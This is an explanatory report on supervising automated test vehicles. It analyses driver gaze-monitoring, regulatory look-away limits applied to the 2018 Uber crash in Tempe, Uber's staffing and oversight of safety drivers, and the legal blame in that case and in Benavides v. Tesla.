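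An infrared camera films the driver, and software estimates her head direction from the outer corners of her eyes and the angles of her jaw. The system uses only the yaw, or left-right angle. Three forward-facing cameras and a lidar locate vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side. An object counts as observed if it lies within a 10-degree region where the driver's head is pointing. Objects in a further 5-degree region count as half observed, to allow for peripheral vision.

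Seven people acted as safety drivers for a total of 25 laps of a route in Sydney. The researchers analysed each lap at a T-junction where the car turned from a street with some traffic into a busy one. They divided the laps by how many objects the driver had observed, using k-means clustering, a method that groups similar cases without learning from correct answers. This put 15 laps in a "regular" attention group and 10 in a "low" one. At junctions with few pedestrians, drivers observed no more than 20% of the vehicles on laps in the low group, compared with 30% to 60% in the regular group.

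The study gives no accuracy figure, because nobody independently rated how attentive the drivers were. A method that divides data into two groups will produce two even if every driver is attentive. Gerling Konrad and colleagues instead point to a pattern over time. All seven drivers had regular attention on their first lap, but only two kept it on every lap, which the researchers interpret as automation complacency.

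None of the ten low-attention laps was a driver's first lap, which is unlikely to be pure chance. If each driver's low-attention laps had fallen at random among that driver's laps, the probability of this would be only about 3%. Drivers may have become complacent, but they may instead have needed fewer head movements to check a junction they had already seen, or checked it with their eyes alone. The result also depends heavily on one driver, who accounts for five of the ten low-attention laps.

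The system would have been a poor safeguard in Tempe. Looking down at the centre console is mainly a change in pitch, which the classifier ignores, so it could have recorded the safety driver as observing whatever was ahead of her. Elaine Herzberg would also have come within 15 metres of the car only about 0.8 seconds before impact, too late to brake. Its 15-metre range is more reasonable for a car turning slowly at a junction.

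The classifier also treats parked cars like moving ones, and pedestrians on the pavement like those in the road. A driver who sensibly ignores a row of parked cars can therefore score badly. Gerling Konrad and colleagues planned to add map data to help identify which objects mattered.

#### Finding the object a driver is looking at

Later work has focused on identifying more precisely which object the driver is looking at, using the eyes as well as the head. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) presents this as the next step after systems that detect closed eyes and phone use. One proposed use is to confirm that the driver is looking at the relevant hazard when the car hands back control.

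*TransGaze-Object* (2026) trains a single neural network that takes in the driver's face and the objects in the traffic scene and predicts which object, if any, she is looking at. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) uses separate modules, which first estimate the gaze from images of the face and then match it to an object in the forward view. Separate modules should help engineers find which step went wrong.

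Both approaches need very precise gaze estimates when the driver is looking at something distant. At 50 metres, an error of 5 degrees moves the estimated point of gaze by about 4.4 metres, more than the width of a lane on Mill Avenue. The system might then record that a driver saw a pedestrian when the driver was looking at the next lane.

If the estimates become good enough, an automated vehicle could alert its safety driver only when the driver has missed something important, but its software would have to identify what is important. Uber's software tracked Herzberg for over four seconds while predicting that she would stay out of the car's way, so it might not have alerted the driver to her. A simpler rule that limits how long the driver may look away works even when the software interprets the scene incorrectly.

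### How long a driver may look away

European and international rules now set limits of this kind for new production cars. They show how long regulators will let a driver look away, though they do not apply to a US prototype like Uber's.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) set the EU's limits on how long a driver can look down before the car must warn her. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h (31 mph) or more, and 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Looking down means looking into an area that begins 30 degrees below eye level and excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them. In difficult conditions, the system may take up to 1.5 seconds longer.

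According to the UK government, the EU requirement has applied to new vehicle types since 7 July 2024. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that in March 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted a regulation based on it.

The EU's test is fairly easy to pass. A single test driver is enough, and she normally wears no glasses, hat or mask. The rule does not address a phone held high enough to fall within the margin around the windscreen, as the one in Philadelphia may have been. Drivers can turn the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

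Level 2 systems have their own rule, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). In its original version, if the driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds, the car must ask her to look back. Within another 3 seconds, it must add a sound or vibration or make the warning stronger. If she still does not respond, the car must begin an emergency procedure to stop at most 18 seconds after she first looked away. At 45 mph, it would travel about 360 metres in that time.

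A glance back at the road as short as 0.2 seconds can reset this count, as one did with Ford's system in San Antonio. UNECE therefore also requires carmakers to address repeated short glances away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road, but lets them choose the method.

The EU rule lets a car turn off its distraction warning while a Level 2 system with suitable monitoring is active. A car could therefore warn a driver after 3.5 seconds when she is steering, but only after 5 seconds when the car is steering. The longer delay makes some sense because a car that steers itself will not drift out of its lane while she looks down. It makes less sense for hazards the automation fails to detect, since the driver needs just as much time to respond to those.

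Euro NCAP's tests are voluntary, but carmakers want the ratings. Its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets each carmaker declare a limit of between 3 and 4 seconds for a single long glance away from the road, and a separate limit on the cumulative time of short glances. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* describes the distraction caused by short glances as repeated looks away that reduce awareness until the driver has watched the road long enough to reassess it. AttenD's buffer addresses the same problem.

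Auto Express reports that distraction and drowsiness alerts were worth two points under Euro NCAP's old scheme, while driver monitoring is worth up to 25 from 2026. Euro NCAP says a car must continuously track the driver's eyes and head to earn the highest ratings, and that sensing grip on the wheel is no longer enough.

#### The limits applied to Tempe

The Tempe driver's last look down began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds. To stop in time from 44 mph, she had to start braking hard no later than about 1.1 seconds before impact. The table shows when each limit would have produced a warning. The last column assumes that she braked fully 1.5 seconds after the warning. That is roughly the average response time to a sound in the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to takeover studies.

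| Limit | Warning before impact | Time left to start braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (AttenD, full buffer) | 4 s | 2.9 s | Car stops in time |
| 3 s (Euro NCAP, strictest) | 3 s | 1.9 s | Car stops in time |
| 3.5 s (EU, 50 km/h or more) | 2.5 s | 1.4 s | Impact at about 13 mph |
| 4 s (Euro NCAP, most lenient) | 2 s | 0.9 s | Impact at about 32 mph |
| 5 s (UN Regulation 171) | 1 s | None | Impact before she brakes |
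| 6 s (EU, 20 to 50 km/h) | Never | None | No warning |

The EU's 6-second limit suits slow traffic but fails on a faster road, and it would not have applied at the car's speed. The 5-second limit would have triggered a warning just as the driver looked up on her own. The EU's 3.5-second limit would have triggered one equally late if the system had used the full extra 1.5 seconds allowed.

Half a second makes a large difference in these results, and the start of the glance is known only to about that precision. The assumed response time is also optimistic, because an attention warning, unlike a collision warning, only prompts the driver to look up and doesn't indicate that there is something to brake for. She would then have had to find Herzberg, realise that the car was not going to stop and decide to brake. If that had added a second, she could have stopped in time only under the AttenD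 limit.

The limit on how long a test vehicle's safety driver may look away from the road should therefore depend on the vehicle's speed and on whether another system can brake. If only the driver can brake hard, as in Tempe, even 3 seconds is generous at 45 mph. The limit can reasonably be a little longer in a car with a working automatic emergency braking (AEB) system.

An earlier glance on the same trip lasted 26.5 seconds, longer than every limit in the table. The driver might have put her phone away after the first few warnings, long before the car reached Herzberg. Such a change in her behaviour matters more than the exact timing of the final warning, but is harder to predict.

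### What the direction of the eyes leaves out

UNECE acknowledges in its regulation that current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. A driver thinking about an argument at home can keep her eyes on the traffic and stay within every limit in the table.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe several ways people fail to notice what they are looking at. In change blindness, a person misses an obvious change in a scene, especially if a blink or an obstruction hides it as it happens. When researchers removed the usual clues of motion and light, drivers missed changes to traffic signs even after being told to look for them. In inattention blindness, a person misses an object because she is occupied with something else, such as a conversation. Drivers at junctions sometimes look towards an approaching motorcycle and still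 pull out in front of it.

The opposite error also occurs, because a driver can notice things she isn't looking at. Sharp vision covers only about 2 degrees, and more than 95% of the visual field lies outside it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos cite evidence that experienced drivers can keep a car in its lane using peripheral vision alone. Drivers relying on it respond slowly, however, when a car ahead brakes suddenly. A supervisor looking at a screen near the windscreen therefore still sees some of the road, but probably not enough to do her job.

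Eye direction is more reliable for detecting inattention than for confirming attention. A supervisor who has looked into her lap for five seconds is almost certainly not monitoring the road, but she may also fail to monitor it while looking straight ahead. A developer's report that its safety drivers looked at the road for 95% of a shift shows only that they were in a position to notice hazards during that time.

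This limitation becomes more important as carmakers let drivers take their hands off the wheel. An April 2026 proposal to amend UN Regulation 171, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let a car go without asking the driver to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that under rules of this kind the car checks only whether the driver is looking ahead, while more capable automation makes drivers less attentive. Keeping hands on the wheel does not solve that problem either, but it saves the time needed to reach for the wheel when a driver does react.

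### Whether warnings keep people watching

Drivers usually respond to a warning, but they may respond only as much as the system requires. The month-long Tesla trial showed that they can learn to respond just before a silent reminder turns into a sound. A developer who counted only escalated warnings there would have seen the number fall and concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

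The cars in that trial measured attention by the force on the steering wheel, so drivers could pass the check without looking up. A camera measures something closer to what the job requires, but drivers can learn its timing as well. If its timer resets after a brief look at the road, they can learn to look up only briefly. A buffer that refills gradually is harder to satisfy with brief looks, because a driver has to watch the road for about as long as she looked away.

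Kircher, Ahlström and their colleagues tested AttenD's warnings on seven drivers in ordinary traffic and found only small changes in where the drivers looked. These drivers were steering for themselves and had little inattention to correct, so warnings might have a larger effect on people supervising automation. In the IIHS study of Volvo drivers, the group with improved reminders showed signs of such an effect, but the researchers had not assigned drivers to the groups at random.

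Reminders can get drivers to look at the road and still not prevent a crash. In the test-track experiments, more than a quarter of drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. A convincing trial of driver monitoring would therefore have to measure whether warned drivers catch more staged failures than unwarned ones. Because the warnings are triggered by where drivers look, measuring gaze alone would show only whether the warnings change it.

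Frequent warnings also become less effective. Drivers in the Tesla trial received a reminder about every three miles. If the automation makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 miles (an invented rate), a driver reminded that often gets more than 3,000 reminders for every mistake she needs to catch, so she has good reason to treat the next reminder as a nuisance. A stricter limit gives more time in an emergency, as the Tempe figures show, but it also produces more warnings that turn out to be unnecessary.

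A warning to the driver can carry a consequence. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it fitted its cars with a Nauto camera system that analyses the driver's gaze in real time. According to the NTSB, the system chimes when the driver has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to the driver's manager, who reviews the video and decides whether to act. Uber described it as a coaching tool.

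An employee who knows that her manager will see each lapse has a reason to pay attention that a car owner lacks. The NTSB concluded that the camera, together with a second person in the car, "begins to address" the failures of oversight behind the crash. That wording is fair because Uber gave no figures on how often its drivers looked away before and after the change. "Several seconds" is also too imprecise to show whether the chime would have sounded in time on Mill Avenue.

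People have also deliberately fooled more than one kind of sensor. Combining cameras with wheel sensors makes this harder, and a manager who reviews the video may notice a trick that the software does not detect.

Calinescu and colleagues propose a system that adjusts the car's speed as well as its alerts to suit the driver's state. It aims to balance the risk of a crash against the nuisance of the alerts and the time lost on the journey. If the driver is still inattentive after a while, it switches to a new combination of alerts and speed. They designed it for cars that can stop safely by themselves, and left its use with Level 2 cars and test drivers for later work.

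Slowing down works even if neither the driver nor the software has noticed the hazard. If Uber's car had begun to brake gently, at 2 m/s², once the safety driver had looked down for 3 seconds, it would have reached Herzberg's path at about 29 mph instead of 39, and about half a second later, when she would have walked roughly another 0.7 metres. The drawback is that the car slows in traffic whenever its supervisor looks away for too long, which would annoy the drivers behind but gives the supervisor and her employer a strong reason to prevent it.

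## How safety drivers are staffed, overseen and held responsible

A safety driver's employer decides how long she sits in the driver's seat, who sits beside her, what other tasks she must do there, and what happens if a manager catches her with a phone. Uber made these decisions for 254 safety drivers in Tempe, and several of its choices made the drivers more likely to miss a hazard.

### The job as Uber designed it

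According to the NTSB, Uber required applicants to be at least 21, with one to three years' driving experience and a fairly clean record. Training took at least three weeks. Trainees studied company policy, practised on a closed course and on public roads, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the final week, a mentor rode with them and decided whether they were ready.

The driver in the Tempe crash completed this training and later refresher classes, and the NTSB ruled out her driving experience and knowledge of the ADS as factors. But even skilled drivers can supervise an automated car poorly, because when the car steers itself, they get no immediate sign that their attention has lapsed.

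Uber required its drivers to keep their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, partly to keep them vigilant. The posture is probably tiring to hold for hours, and relaxing it makes no difference while the software is working. The driver told police that she had kept her hands near the wheel, but the cabin video did not show them there.

Uber also gave drivers a reason to look away from the road. They had to tag unusual events on the tablet as soon as conditions were safe, using one or two touches while the car was moving. When a driver took over from the ADS, two icons appeared for ten seconds, during which a car at 45 mph covers about 200 metres. Uber asked her to press one, if possible, to record whether the situation had been hazardous. It was therefore asking her to attend to the tablet just after she had taken control, when she most needed to watch the road.

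Uber allowed its safety drivers to drive for up to ten hours a day and required them to take a break after at most four and a half hours. Its only communication with them about fatigue was a February 2018 memo, which reminded supervisors that tired drivers could go home without penalty. Fatigue played no part in the Tempe crash, but people in the simulator experiments were detecting fewer hazards within 40 minutes, long before Uber required a break.

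### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other, called an event tagger, sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, tracked the car's path and noted anything unusual.

Uber merged the driver and event tagger jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars and that the new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both. The driver in the Tempe crash had started her training as an event tagger and switched to the combined job on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

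Press reports after the crash said some employees had warned managers that staying alert through hours of monotonous driving would be harder alone. An Uber spokesman said the second person had been there to collect data, not for safety.

The NTSB points out that a second operator can detect a hazard, act to prevent a crash and remind the driver of her responsibilities. Removing the second operator took away this backup and gave the driver more to do, because she had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

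Running more cars with the same staff also multiplies the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, a pair misses 10% of the software's dangerous failures and a lone driver misses 20%. If a company moves each member of its pairs into a separate car, it doubles its test miles but quadruples the number of uncorrected failures.

### What a second person adds

Adding a second person to the car helps less than it would if the two people's lapses were unrelated, because they travel the same dull route in the same darkness, trust the same software and talk to each other. Each may also relax because the other is watching. Suppose the driver misses 20% of dangerous failures and the passenger misses half. If their lapses were unrelated, together they would miss 10%. If the passenger instead misses 80% of the failures that the driver misses, together they miss 16%.

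A passenger also has less time to act than the driver. The NTSB mentions a laptop at the event tagger's seat but no brake pedal, so the tagger could probably do little more than call out. On Mill Avenue, an attentive driver had about 2.7 seconds after the curve before she needed to brake hard. If she took 1.5 seconds to respond to a shout, a tagger would have had 1.2 seconds to recognise the danger and call out.

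A colleague would probably have been more useful in Tempe as a deterrent. Few people would play a television programme throughout a shift with a co-worker beside them, especially if the company encourages employees to report each other. The deterrent works even if the co-worker rarely looks at the road, but it fails if two friends tolerate each other's phone use. Changing the pairs regularly would make that less likely. Uber could have estimated the size of the effect by comparing cabin videos from before and after it switched from two operators per car to one.

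### Videos that managers rarely watched

Uber had a camera facing the driver in each test car. The company told the NTSB that managers checked videos at random, but it kept records only when they found a violation, so it could not show how often they checked. It also said that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation.

Oversight therefore depended on drivers reporting themselves or each other. By leaving drivers alone in their cars, Uber removed the person most likely to see a violation and prompt a manager to check the video.

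The penalties were also inconsistent. Uber classed using a phone while operating a vehicle as a critical infraction, which was supposed to lead to dismissal. Of the 18 drivers it caught between April 2017 and February 2018, it dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB does not describe the retraining cases, and retraining may have been reasonable in some of them. But a driver who knew the figures could conclude that managers would probably never catch her and that, if they did, she had an even chance of keeping her job.

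Better checks would have taken little time. A supervisor could look at ten still images from random moments in a trip and review the full video if at least three show the driver looking down. A driver who looks down for 34% of the trip, as the Tempe driver did while the car was moving, would have a 72% chance of triggering a review, compared with about 1% for a driver who looks down for 5% of the trip. Over two such trips, the first driver's chance of at least one review would rise to 92%.

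Uber had 16 supervisors in Tempe, or one for about every 16 drivers. At a minute per check, each supervisor could have checked all of their drivers in about 16 minutes. These calculations assume that the images come from moments far enough apart to be independent. A supervisor would also have to distinguish a driver using the tablet from one using a phone, so the check leads to a review and not directly to a penalty.

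The NTSB found that Uber also failed to enforce its drug-testing policy. The policy required tests before hiring, at random and after a crash, but Uber never tested this driver, even after the crash, when her supervisor came to the scene. Investigators found no evidence that drugs had impaired her, so the missing tests did not cause the crash.

Nobody at Uber's self-driving division worked solely on managing safety risks. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, handled them alongside other duties. A manager responsible for both operations and safety faces a conflict of interest whenever a safeguard, such as a second person in each car, reduces the number of tests the company can run.

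### What Uber changed

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had changed the job as well as the software.

| Part of the job | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Driver's tasks | Watch the road, take over and tag events | Watch the road and take over |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after at most 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
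| Cabin video | Managers rarely reviewed it | Software reports long looks away to a manager |
| Phone rule | Part of a general policy booklet | A separate policy that each employee acknowledges |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate safety department |

The second employee now tagged events and was also explicitly responsible for watching the road and the ADS. Using the tablet still takes attention away from that duty, but a lapse by the second employee is less dangerous than one by the driver. New training covered how the two should communicate, which matters because the second employee can only warn the driver.

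Having two people also makes the four-hour limit more practical, because they can swap seats halfway through an eight-hour shift. But they can still drive for two hours before a compulsory break, which is three times as long as the simulator drives in which attention declined.

Uber also let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern, which gave drivers a way to report problems with the job itself, such as a distracting tablet. Under the earlier system, they mainly reported each other's misconduct.

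The NTSB thought the organisational changes could be the most valuable in the long term. But Uber was then testing on a short loop, where a second person in each car cost relatively little. A company with a large fleet has a stronger financial reason to go back to one person per car.

### Industry guidance

In March 2015, before the crash, SAE International published J3018, its guidelines for testing prototype automated driving systems on public roads. According to the NTSB, the document gives moderately detailed advice on training and overseeing the people who supervise the tests from inside the car. It also advises developers on choosing routes, moving gradually to more complex areas and deciding how the driver or the system should disengage the automation.

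J3018 set no performance criteria or test procedures, so a developer could follow its training advice without finding out how many software failures its drivers would catch.

More specialised guidance followed, all of it voluntary. In November 2019, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice on selecting, training and overseeing test drivers. In 2021, the British standards body BSI published PAS 1884, a guide for safety operators in automated vehicle trials.

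*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists a fatigue management programme for the company's trained vehicle operators among its safety practices. Waymo later published a framework for preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue risk. For example, a company might limit night shifts, use a camera to detect drowsiness, and replace a driver who shows signs of it.

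### What regulators have required

Some regulators have required companies to meet conditions before testing on public roads. The NTSB compared three US states in 2019 and found large differences in their requirements.

California required a permit even if a driver was in the car. Companies had to train their drivers and test first in controlled conditions. The driver had to be physically controlling the car or actively monitoring it. Companies also had to report crashes and, once a year, how often the driver or the system had disengaged the automation.

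Requiring developers to report disengagements each year can encourage risky behaviour. A 2019 paper by Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, cited by the NTSB, criticised the requirement for its unintended effects. A developer can report fewer disengagements by making the system stay engaged in more dangerous situations. By the same logic, it could tell safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would also lower the number but leave them less time to prevent a crash.

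Pennsylvania's July 2018 guidance, which the Tempe crash influenced, was more specific about staffing. To test above 25 mph, a company needed either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single driver. It also had to take measures against fatigue and inattention. The permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had obtained one, after the state asked each of them for more information. All six used two people per car.

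Arizona required much less of companies like Uber. Under a March 2018 executive order, companies testing empty cars had to state in writing that they met certain conditions, including that the car could reach a reasonably safe state if its automated driving system failed. Companies with a person in the car only had to follow ordinary traffic rules. Arizona in effect treated that person as a sufficient safeguard, without checking how the company trained or monitored them. The governor suspended Uber's tests after the crash, but other companies could still test in the same way in late 2019.

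The same issue arises in countries that allow supervisors to work outside the car. Britain's code of practice for trials, first published in 2015, calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to take control. The code is guidance rather than law. In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidance allowing fully automated taxis in approved areas to use remote safety officers, at least one for every three vehicles. Someone responsible for three cars can't watch each of them continuously, so the cars have to handle sudden emergencies themselves.

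### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB cannot order companies or governments to act, but it can make recommendations. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB urged NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every developer testing an ADS on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether each developer had appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of its safety drivers.

These reports were voluntary at the time, and NHTSA did not assess them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver. In 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and in January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme for assessing vehicles that use them. These steps address only part of the problem, because crash reports reveal weak supervision only after a crash, and a company with weak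 supervision can stay out of a voluntary programme.

The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require developers to apply before testing and that the state have experts evaluate the applications. Each application would have to explain how the company planned to manage the risks of crashes and inattentive operators. The NTSB asked the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state and local officials, to encourage other states to do the same.

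The National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Uber finish introducing a safety management system, a formal way to identify risks and keep checking whether safeguards work. Uber expected to finish by 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora.

### Who answered for the crash

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Elaine Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

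The NTSB investigates accidents to prevent others, not to assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Calling one factor the probable cause does not mean that the others mattered less to the outcome. An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. According to Volvo's simulation, the emergency braking that Uber had switched off would probably have done the same.

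The Maricopa County Attorney's Office would normally have handled the criminal case, but it initially stepped aside because it had a conflict of interest, having worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019, prosecutors in neighbouring Yavapai County found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and sent the question of the driver's liability back to Maricopa County.

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person to face charges. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the *Arizona State Law Journal*'s website, prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment on 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour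 if she completed probation.

At the hearing, Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Jaynes Morrison, asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said that Uber should share the blame, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). He argued that a crash would eventually happen with no second employee in the car. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

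Uber had also assigned the safety driver to tag events on a tablet, but the tablet's records rule out tagging as the reason she was looking down.

The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. According to NHPR, her lawyers said that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested these accounts. If her lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but Uber would share more of the responsibility if it expected drivers to follow work messages while the car was moving.

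*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone else, to respond instantly when an automated car fails. It is not, and Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to be of use. But Vasquez had a duty to watch the road whether or not the car alerted her, and an attentive driver would have had seconds to respond.

Criminal law may also be easier to apply to one driver than to a company. A prosecutor can point to a driver who watched a screen instead of the road. Uber contributed to the crash through many decisions about software, staffing and oversight. Different people may have made those decisions, and each decision may have seemed defensible to the person who made it. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury decided its share of the fault either.

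### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the fault between a driver and a company in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, with Autopilot steering and his foot on the accelerator, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo later sued Tesla alongside her estate.

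Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a jury should decide. McGee had admitted to driving unsafely, but the judge did not think this automatically made him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but let the jury consider defective design and failure to warn.

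The design claim resembles the NTSB's criticism of Uber. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge found that a jury could reasonably consider Autopilot defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for. The school's later commentary on the trial identifies a second major theory, that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive, and suggests that the jury agreed with both. On this view, a driver's inattention does not excuse the company if its design should have prevented or limited it.

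In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that its car was not defective, that McGee alone caused the injuries and that it had no duty to warn. Judge Bloom refused in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, The Daily Record reported.

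Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award is about 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages but about 1.6 times the full amount before the jury divided fault, so the limit would reduce the award only if the court used Tesla's share.

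Tesla and the plaintiffs still disagreed in late 2026 about what had caused the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

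The verdict does not show how a court would have divided the fault in Tempe. Vasquez's conduct is harder to excuse than McGee's, because she was an employee trained to expect mistakes from the software, while he was a customer who testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. But employers are generally liable in civil law for their employees' negligence at work, so Uber might have had to pay for her mistakes as well as its own. Uber also had more control over its drivers than Tesla has over its customers, because it chose their hours, could watch their videos and could dismiss them.

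### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they had little power to control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person closest to the system absorbs the blame, which protects the company and its technology. Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

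She argues that automation moves control from the operator to the machine and its designers, but people still expect the operator to prevent accidents. When something goes wrong, the operator's mistake is easy to see, while the decisions that made it likely or dangerous are spread across a company. Blaming the operator can leave those decisions unchanged.

Much of the Tempe case fits this description. Uber, not Vasquez, decided to delay the software's braking, switch off Volvo's emergency braking and have her work alone. Its managers also rarely checked whether drivers were watching the road, yet prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

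The main objection to calling the safety driver merely a scapegoat is a strong one, because she controlled the things for which prosecutors blamed her. Uber had told her not to use a phone, and she could have put it away. She could also have braked at any time, and would probably have had time to act if she had been watching. Her duty was clear and feasible, at least on that trip, and she chose to break it.

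The term fits better when even an attentive supervisor could not have prevented the crash. In the earlier example of two cars driving side by side, a sudden drift left the supervisor one second to respond. A company that blamed her for the collision would be holding her responsible for something she had almost no chance to control.

Vasquez's fault does not reduce Uber's. A jury in a civil case may have to divide fault into percentages that add up to 100, but moral responsibility doesn't have to be divided. A driver who watches television and an employer who relies on her without checking can both be fully to blame.

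Even if 95% of Uber's 254 drivers in Tempe had always obeyed the phone rule, about 13 would have broken it. Each could have obeyed, so each would be responsible for her own choice. But only Uber could plan for the whole group. It could check the videos, put a second person in the car and make sure that emergency braking did not depend solely on a driver who might look away.
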